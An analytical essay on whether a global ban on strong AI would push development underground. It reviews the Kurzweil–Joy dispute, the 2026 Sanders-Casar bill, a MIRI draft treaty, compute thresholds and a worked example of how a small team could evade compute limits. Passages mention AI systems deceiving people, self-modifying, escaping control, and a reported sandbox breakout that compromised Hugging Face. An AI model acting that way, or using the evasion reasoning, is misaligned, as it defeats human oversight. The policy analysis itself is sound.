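# A worldwide ban on strong AI: secret development, unintended emergence and the loss of standards

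## The proposed ban and the objection that it would drive development underground

A worldwide ban on strong AI would make it illegal, in every country, to develop artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability. Supporters want a ban because they think nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. Critics have long argued that a ban would not stop the technology. As computing gets cheaper, they argue, somebody would build strong AI in secret, or it would arise without anyone intending it. Either way, the world would lack the ethical frameworks and safety standards that legal developers work out step by step. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put forward the best-known version of this objection in 2000, in a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Joy.

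### Terms

"Strong AI" has two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the claim, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Others use it for a level of ability. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Kurzweil told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he meant "artificial intelligence at human levels and beyond".

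Both meanings of strong AI came up in the conversation that started the dispute. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled hearing Kurzweil predict in 1998 that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, his reply has little bearing on a ban, since a machine that is not conscious could still plan and invent better than people. From here on, strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, whether or not it has a mind.

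That definition covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at nearly all of them.

A ban is a legal prohibition on developing a class of AI, with no fixed end date. A pause is a halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. Relinquishment is Joy's word for giving up a field of research because its results are too dangerous, which scientists could agree to do without a law. Regulated development, the main alternative to a ban, allows development to continue under tests, audits, licences or limits on its pace.

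### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). As quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, five of them from Nobel laureates. Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute also listed researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

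A signatory writing in Asia Times called the demand a global ban and distinguished it from the temporary pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. The descriptions differ because of how the demand is worded. The two conditions must be met before the prohibition can be lifted, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that it ends, and the demand sets no end date and appoints no body to judge whether they have been met. It is therefore a ban in the sense used here, though one that could be lifted. It is also narrower than a ban on all strong AI, because it leaves AGI legal. Lawmakers have since proposed bills, and researchers have drafted a treaty, that would give such a prohibition legal force.

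### Vinge and Joy

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge claimed that laws cannot stop strong AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He took his account of how this would happen from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successors. Vinge called the resulting break in history the singularity.

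Vernor Vinge thought no one could prevent the technological singularity if it was possible at all. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding these advances, he argued, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

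Vinge's reason is competition rather than secrecy. His "someone else" might be a rival country working openly under its own laws. A treaty that bound every country would remove that rival, and the argument would then need somebody who builds strong AI despite the law and gets away with it. Vinge did not explain how that would happen. He did contribute another part of the later objection, the idea that strong AI might arise by accident. He wrote that the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He also suggested that computer networks, if they spread widely enough, might seem to wake up all at once.

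He was less fatalistic than his most quoted lines suggest. He allowed that it might never happen, because if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, hardware might level off well short of the brain. If it did happen, he thought people would still set the initial conditions and could make them better or worse.

Seven years later Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, began from a similar forecast and came to the opposite conclusion. He expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and closely guarded information, but the new technologies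 would require neither large facilities nor rare materials; "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". Joy rejected defensive shields as no safer than the things they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only option left was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 made the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons part of international law. According to Joy, the Americans realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little effort to copy, so whoever creates them ends up arming terrorists and hostile states. This answers Vinge, because a government that expects others to copy its invention quickly has a selfish reason not to go first. The answer applies to AI only to the extent that governments expect strong AI to be used against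 its makers soon, rather than to give them a lasting lead.

Joy called verifying compliance "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He noted that it gets harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a legitimate one, and here the forbidden activities would be part of ordinary commerce. He therefore expected inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and expected people to resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues even if they would suffer greatly for it.

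Joy's argument contains a tension that he did not resolve. To frighten his readers, he made the technology look easy to build, and this made his remedy less plausible, because inspectors have very little to inspect if knowledge alone is enough to build something dangerous.

### Kurzweil, More and the underground

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real. He had alerted Joy to them himself, and often defended him against people who called the scenarios impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected Joy's remedy. Giving up broad areas of technology, he wrote, would only push them underground, where work would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Less stable and less responsible people, such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on the deadly expertise. He made the same argument to Congress in 2003 in almost the same words.

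Kurzweil argued that a ban would drive the work underground because there is no single thing to stop. His main example was nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of miniaturisation in every industry, reached through hundreds of small steps that are each harmless. To halt it, a government would have to halt nearly all technology, which would require a totalitarian state like the one in *Brave New World*. He argued that any company or country that tried this alone would ruin itself economically.

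This reasoning is about nanotechnology, and how well it applies to AI depends on how scattered AI development is. Frontier development is not very scattered at present. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants an international prohibition, pointed out in Persuasion in June 2026 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. He added that the data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible on satellite images. But Miotti granted that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists. So a leading advocate of the ban accepts a good part of Kurzweil's forecast and treats it as a reason to hurry.

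In another argument, Kurzweil told Congress that the surest way to prevent defensive technologies is to give up the knowledge they depend on. His evidence was the computer virus. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but an "immune system" of protective software grew up because responsible programmers had the same knowledge as the attackers. In *Promise and Peril* he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks, without giving a source. The comparison is limited because a virus attack leaves the defenders alive to learn from it. Kurzweil replied that society would take a lethal threat far more seriously, but the extra effort would not give anyone a second try if the first failure was final.

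The claim about lost standards comes from an article Kurzweil wrote for *CIO Magazine*, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. He argued that broad relinquishment would distract people from the vital task of developing ethical and legal standards along with the defences. He thought technology was most likely to "embody widespread human values" if it advanced openly and in small increments, with each step subject to market acceptance. Otherwise, he expected an unstable world in which dangerous applications would probably dominate, and he blamed "highly restrictive regulation", secret government programmes and underground development for that outcome. He was defending open markets with some oversight, so he might have opposed the strict licensing of AI that some people now use his argument to support.

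Kurzweil cited genetic engineering as evidence that gradual standards work. In his 2003 testimony he praised the Human Genome Project for spending 3 to 5 percent of its budgets on ethical, legal and social questions, and said that none of the dire warnings about genetically modified organisms had come true. In 2014, in Time's *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, he applied the lesson to AI. Scientists had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to assess the dangers of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. He wrote that the resulting guidelines had worked very well, with no significant problems in 39 years. He expected human-level AI in 2029 and thought that left enough time to devise ethical standards for it.

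If his account of Asilomar is right, it supports the view that rules can be developed while research remains legal. It is not evidence that a lasting prohibition would have driven gene splicing underground, because biologists resumed work under the guidelines.

Kurzweil also conceded that relinquishment "at the right level" is part of a responsible answer to real dangers, a point that people who quote him usually omit. He and Joy differed only over how broad the forbidden area should be. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build physical devices that could replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a device could copy itself only after fetching the instructions from a secure central server.

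A supporter of the 2025 Statement could argue that a ban on superintelligence is the kind of narrow relinquishment Kurzweil accepted, because it leaves medical AI, translation and most other uses alone. But Kurzweil's examples remove a dangerous feature and leave the valuable product on sale, so engineers lose little by complying. The dangerous ability of superintelligence is also what makes it valuable, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

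Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, took a harder line. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are frightening and comparatively easy to detect, and he did not believe that six billion people would all renounce technologies that promised wealth, health and military strength. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with hateful and authoritarian ones. He accepted narrow, voluntary limits but expected reckless developers to ignore those too. He concluded that open societies should speed up development so that they could defend themselves.

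More had a separate objection that did not depend on secret development. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. Evidence about whether a ban could be enforced would not change the mind of someone who holds that view.

People can worry that a ban would drive development underground without believing that the technology is inevitable. In *Open the Future*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the futurist Jamais Cascio insisted that technological development is not a law of the universe and that people should choose their future. He still thought it dangerous to try to prevent a singularity, because controls drive powerful technologies into the hands of secretive government agencies, political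 movements and global corporations. An inspector would look for these groups in different places than for the terrorists Kurzweil had in mind.

### The argument in numbered premises

None of these writers set the objection out in full. Put together from their texts, it runs:

1. The means of building strong AI will become cheap and widely accessible.
2. Under a ban, some people will build it in secret, and the enforcers will not catch them in time.
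3. Strong AI may also arise from systems that nobody built for that purpose.
4. A ban ends the gradual growth of ethics and standards that goes with legal development.
5. So strong AI arrives anyway, in worse hands and with less preparation than if development had stayed legal.

The claim about cost (premise 1) requires the objector to show that the banned ability itself will become cheap enough for a hidden group to afford. Supporters of a ban can accept that computers in general are getting cheaper without accepting this. The objector must also show that the price would keep falling under the ban, when the companies that now pay for better chips and methods would have lost much of their reason to do so.

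Secret development (premise 2) depends on the words "in time", because enforcers can miss a project for years and still stop it if they find it before it succeeds. The objection therefore requires someone who has the motive, people and equipment, and who can stay hidden long enough to finish. The falling price of development matters little for large states, which could pay for a secret programme today, but it is decisive for terrorists.

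Unintended emergence (premise 3) is a separate way strong AI could arise under a ban. Deterrence does not work against it, because nobody involved means to break the law. The objector must show that systems a ban permits could become strong AI without their makers noticing. That alone would not count against a ban, since such accidents can also happen where development is legal, and probably more often, with more people building bigger systems. The objector must also show that a world under a ban would be slower to recognise the accident or worse at handling it.

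The comparison between the two policies depends mostly on the claim about ethics and standards (premise 4). Anyone who relies on this claim must show that standards develop mainly through building strong AI, so that people could not work them out by studying weaker, legal systems or during the extra time a ban would provide. They must also explain who would obey the standards, since a group willing to defy a worldwide criminal ban is unlikely to submit to a safety audit, and such a group would exist under regulated development too. Kurzweil and More answer that legal developers stay ahead of the outlaws and protect everyone else. This requires another large assumption, that careful developers can build strong AI first and that their systems can then hold off those built by careless developers.

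The conclusion (5) rests on two more assumptions. The first, implied by "anyway", is that the date of strong AI's arrival doesn't matter. If a ban held for forty years and then failed, many people would still think the delay worth having. The second, implied by "worse hands", is that some developers could be trusted with strong AI. Miotti disagrees, arguing that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives with no human control over their actions, and that no technical solution is in sight. If he is right, a careful company and a terrorist cell would produce much the same disaster, only at different dates. More's worry about disarming the responsible becomes serious if careful builders can keep control.

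### Whether strong AI is inevitable

The whole argument rests on a belief that technologies which can exist will exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this belief carefully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Vinge put it more bluntly, writing that if the singularity can happen, it will. Kurzweil added a timetable, in which information technologies double in capability and price-performance about every year.

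Bostrom's version is the most defensible of these but the least useful to an opponent of a ban. It gives no date and applies only while scientific and technological effort continues. A world that banned one class of AI but carried on with the rest of science would meet that condition, so by the conjecture it should eventually develop the banned AI. That could take ten years or three hundred, and the choice between a ban and regulated development depends heavily on which.

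The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has answered the stronger versions of this objection with historical cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built technologies that many had thought inevitable. Governments gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even after an attempted treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas suspects that such lists are too short, because unbuilt weapons leave few records and people later assume that cancelled projects could never have worked.

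The cases show that people sometimes hold back from a powerful technology, but they are weaker evidence that a permanent worldwide ban would work. Many of the projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic quarrels or doubts about feasibility, and fear of the result played little or no part. Some of the technologies also arrived later or elsewhere. A Soviet committee stopped that country's plan for a national computer network, and the internet came from the United States, much as Vinge would have predicted. Maas himself is cautious about AI. He notes that restraint was easier where a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the idea. AI earns money at every stage and many rival companies build it, so public dislike is the only one of these conditions that campaigners could hope to create.

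## What a ban would forbid

Whether enforcers can catch violators of a ban depends first on what the ban forbids. Legislators can forbid an ability, such as outperforming people at most tasks. They can forbid warning signs, which are traits that suggest a system is approaching that ability. Or they can limit inputs, chiefly the chips and computation that developers use to train a model. The most prominent American bill does all three.

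### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and any system that shows one of six warning signs. It would also pause work on other advanced models. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and that companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

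Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. The Associated Press, in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Some AI safety campaigners also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) but wanted "a more measured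 approach". By November Casar was talking about a narrower bill for the next Congress. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026. Bills from British MPs outside the government seldom become law unless ministers give them time in Parliament. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, went further than either legislature by passing an ordinance against superintelligence in November.

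### Forbidding an ability

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued with the announcement, covered any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains, and the clause about easy modification is gone. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

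The first wording would have outlawed AGI, while the second leaves a system at human level legal. The difference was already a practical question on the day of the announcement, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have cited his statement under the first wording, but under the second OpenAI could answer that a system that matches human ability does not exceed it.

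Other texts set different thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, has a much stricter definition than the Sanders-Casar bill. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill about evaluating dangerous systems, lists several traits together, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Bloomington ordinance does too, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*.

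| Text | Level required | Breadth | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September | matches or exceeds humans | a broad range of domains or tasks | or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders-Casar release, 23 September | exceeds humans | most domains | or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Future of Life Institute petition | significantly outperforms all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | none |
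| S. 2938 (2025) | matches or exceeds humans | most domains | and works autonomously for long periods, and might modify itself to escape control |
| Bloomington ordinance | vastly outperforms any human | measures of intelligence | and improves itself autonomously |

The Sanders-Casar wording doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. A model might beat the average adult at most tasks and still do worse at each one than a specialist in that task. It's also unclear what counts as one system. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that a massive cluster of AIs would count as superintelligence if together they were smarter than all of humanity. On that view, a company could break the law by running a great many copies of a model that is legal on its own.

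In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also used a different test, describing superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. This is closer to what frightens supporters of a ban, but it would allow a brilliant system that reliably obeyed its operators and might ban a fairly unintelligent program that had spread too widely to be shut down.

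Under any of these definitions, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular system has the forbidden ability, and the best evidence comes from testing the system after it is built. The main legal objection to defining a ban by its outcome is that criminal law is supposed to tell people beforehand what they must not do, and developers could not reliably predict whether a system would have the forbidden ability.

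Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, made a related objection to the Bloomington ordinance. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong", which leaves people unsure how strong that is. Cate agrees that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, but would rather the city dealt with things it can control, such as its street cameras and its purchases of digital technology.

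Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, concedes that the city can't currently enforce it, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when AI will reach it. The council had already removed possible fines for users and a requirement that 95 percent of eligible voters agree to any repeal. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would make no difference. He hopes that hundreds of cities will pass similar laws and force higher levels of government to act, and he thinks local laws could give individuals grounds to seek court orders against AI companies. That is a reasonable defence of the ordinance as a protest, but the ordinance doesn't help against secret development, because people who hide a project have no reason to fear a law the city can't enforce.

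The sponsors of the federal bill have a better answer because they don't rely on testing finished systems. Roll Call reported that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor leading models at every stage, and the penalties cover attempts to break the law. These provisions only work on companies that come forward. Officials might not learn of anyone else's violation until the system was already running. The department would then have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that met the second half of the bill's definition would be capable of overthrowing the government.

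So a ban on an ability threatens few harmless projects, particularly if it sets the threshold as high as the petition does. It is much more likely to miss dangerous work until it is too late.

### Forbidding warning signs

The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" to catch dangerous work earlier. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, Del Schlangen wrote in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

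Any one of the traits would make a system illegal. According to Schlangen, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to break the law, because the penalties would also apply to recklessness, which in American criminal law generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A company could therefore face penalties if it continued after its own testers had reported one of the traits.

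Schlangen's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. He cites the bill's sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list of prohibited capabilities.

He is clearly right about hacking. MeriTalk describes how OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence on automated research is more debatable. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reported on a University of Cambridge study with 22 authors, some from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It gave figures for Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.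 The share of research that AI carried out with little human supervision rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Schlangen added an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

A defence lawyer could reply that people still direct most of this work. The Cambridge study itself put the automation of most AI research a few years away. But the bill also covers systems that greatly accelerate research, and Schlangen accepts that lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly". I doubt a company would risk its existence on winning that argument.

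Casar seems to accept that the bill would stop some of what companies now do. He wrote in the press release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. He told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill would also have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair their models rather than go to prison. That makes sense for a handful of large companies, but less so under a ban on possession, which could also make criminals of people who keep a copy of an ordinary open model on their own computers.

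This approach has an advantage over a ban on the final ability because trained evaluators can notice these traits before a system surpasses people. How soon they notice depends on how hard they look and on their access to the model, which someone working in secret would not give them. The more likely error is outlawing harmless work, because a model can use the same skills to fix a security hole or exploit it, and to speed up research on medical imaging or on superintelligence.

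The narrower bill that Casar now favours would reduce this problem by focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves. Casar said in a November interview that such a "skinny bill" might even win Republican support. Schlangen points out that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the process as taking place without human input, and Rollo sets the threshold at AI doing essentially all of the training. If lawmakers adopted that test, a company could comply by having one employee approve each step. A stricter test would have to specify how much of the work people must do, and nobody has proposed a figure.

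### Limiting computation and chips

Training compute is easier to define than intelligence. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before starting. Stan reported that the Sanders-Casar bill would apply its pause to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. A company that started training such a system during the pause would break the law even if the model was not dangerous.

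The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban relies mainly on limits of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The halt they propose would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It would stop AI development before it reaches AGI that can automate AI research, so it covers more than the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence.

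They insist on worldwide coverage because they think a national halt would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This is a serious problem for the Sanders-Casar bill, which would bind Americans at once but only direct the government to seek agreements abroad. Casar told reporters that people in the tech industry had raised the same objection.

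Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal everywhere. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could do smaller ones freely. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both models are open, so anyone can download and run them. The draft would let people keep using existing models like these, but no one could train another on that scale. Both training runs fall below the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

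The draft agreement also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. Under this limit, a group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the monitoring requirement quite easily but would still struggle to complete a prohibited run.

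A person could thus break the agreement by assembling too many chips, even before training anything. The main attraction of limiting inputs is that inspectors can look for hardware and electricity use without judging how intelligent a model is, though finding every chip is itself difficult.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. A very large model that predicts protein shapes could exceed the limit without being able to plan anything, while a smaller general model could stay under it and be much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed threshold goes out of date, because better methods and data steadily increase what a model can do with the same amount of training computation. Their draft allows the thresholds to be changed and restricts research into better methods.

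### A small team with an open model

Suppose four engineers download gpt-oss-120B and train it further with 10²¹ operations, which would take about a day and a half on eight H100s. They also write software that lets the model run experiments without supervision. They want a better assistant for AI research and do not intend to build superintelligence.

A ban on an ability would not affect the team unless they succeeded far beyond their plans. In that case, officials would probably find out only when the team published the model or the model did something alarming. If four people could turn gpt-oss-120B into superintelligence in two days, then the original model was easy to modify in that way, and under the clause about easy modification in the sponsors' first summary, OpenAI would already have released a banned system.

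The ban on warning signs would probably make the team criminals straight away, since they are trying to accelerate AI research. They might have broken the law simply by downloading the model, if it can already deceive people or hack into computers. But many other people would have the same file for ordinary reasons, and the authorities would have no practical way to tell whom to investigate.

Limits on computation would allow the team's work even if it is dangerous. The new training uses a tenth of the amount at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, and a ten-thousandth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. The team's eight chips are half the limit of 16. A law could count the original training together with the new training, for a total of just over 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is above the level the MIRI draft prohibits but below the Sanders-Casar threshold. Under the MIRI limit,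 this way of counting would also forbid a student from spending an afternoon training the same model to answer questions about tax law.

To stop this team, then, the MIRI draft would have to rely on its restrictions on research, which are much harder to police than a chip limit. Limits on computation still help indirectly, because they stop anyone from training the more powerful model that the next small team would need as a starting point. But they don't affect models that people have already downloaded, so each stronger open model that companies release before a ban begins permanently gives small groups a better place to start.

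## How falling costs weaken a ban

Better methods could let a group secretly build strong AI on hardware it can legally keep. The MIRI draft outlaws training runs above 10²⁴ operations and lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but the computation needed for any given ability falls every year. The objection's first premise is that this requirement will keep falling until the means of building strong AI are cheap and widely accessible. Whether that is true depends on how fast it falls and whether it would keep falling after a ban had stopped the companies that now drive the decline.

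### Hardware, methods and reuse

Kurzweil relied mainly on cheaper hardware, though the price-performance of AI chips has improved more slowly than the yearly doubling he expected. Cheaper chips don't change what a legal cluster can do, because the MIRI draft limits computing capacity rather than spending, but they do make illegal clusters less expensive. A cluster ten times the legal size would have cost about $5 million in 2025. If prices halved every two and a half years, which is only an assumption, the same cluster would cost $1.25 million after five years. A ban would probably slow this trend, since AI companies are the main customers for the best chips.

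Algorithmic progress also lowers the cost. It includes any improvement in method, such as a better network design or training procedure, that lets a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. Most estimates count better training data too, because researchers find it hard to separate the effects of data and method.

The quickest way for a hidden group to cut its costs is to reuse a published model. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run or modify the model without paying for that training. Sixteen H100 chips would need ten years to repeat the training of gpt-oss-120B, but a hidden group can download the weights in an afternoon. This saving comes only once, because the group must itself pay for any progress beyond the best published model.

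### A worked example

Suppose training an AI to have some ability takes C operations today, and this number falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, the training takes C/gᵗ operations. A group that can perform only B operations must wait until C/gᵗ equals B, which takes ln(C/B)/ln(g) years.

Sixteen H100s perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, that requirement must fall by a factor of 200 before the group can train one in a year. If it falls by a factor of three each year, that will take 4.8 years. The table shows how the wait changes with different rates of progress, a hidden cluster ten times as large, and an ability that needs a hundred times more compute.

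| Fall in compute needed, per year | 10²⁶ operations, 16 chips | 10²⁶ operations, 160 chips | 10²⁸ operations, 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (assumed, under a ban that suppresses research) | 29 years | 16 years | 54 years |
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | 9.0 years |
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 0.7 years | 2.4 years |

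The group must then add a year for the training itself. Nobody knows how much compute strong AI would need, so the 10²⁶ is only an illustration. The rate of progress affects the result much more. If progress is 60-fold a year, even an ability that needs a hundred times more compute comes within reach in less than two and a half years, and a chip limit does little more than delay it. At 1.2-fold a year, the same limit could hold for a generation. Finding hidden chips also helps much more when progress is slow, since catching the larger cluster would gain the enforcers about seven months at 60-fold a year and almost 13 years at 1.2-fold. A ban on large clusters therefore depends heavily on the accompanying restrictions on research.

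### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models by Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites the study's finding that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times a year, which people usually round up to three. The estimate covers pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training that makes models good at reasoning and carrying out long tasks.

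Other figures seem to confirm it, though they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, from the research group Epoch AI, from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and from a study of prices. They imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Epoch's figure is for the compute used to train a model, while the price study's is for the cost of running one. Amodei's figure, a fourfold gain each year, was a guess he made in January 2025 while explaining why a cheap Chinese model should not have surprised anyone.

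More recent estimates are higher and vary more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It also warns that some of these estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten if researchers relaxed their statistical assumptions, and it tentatively attributes most of the improvement to better data. If so, a ban would have to restrict more than research on algorithms, because people who select and clean training text would also be reducing the compute needed for the forbidden ability. Much of their work looks like ordinary editing.

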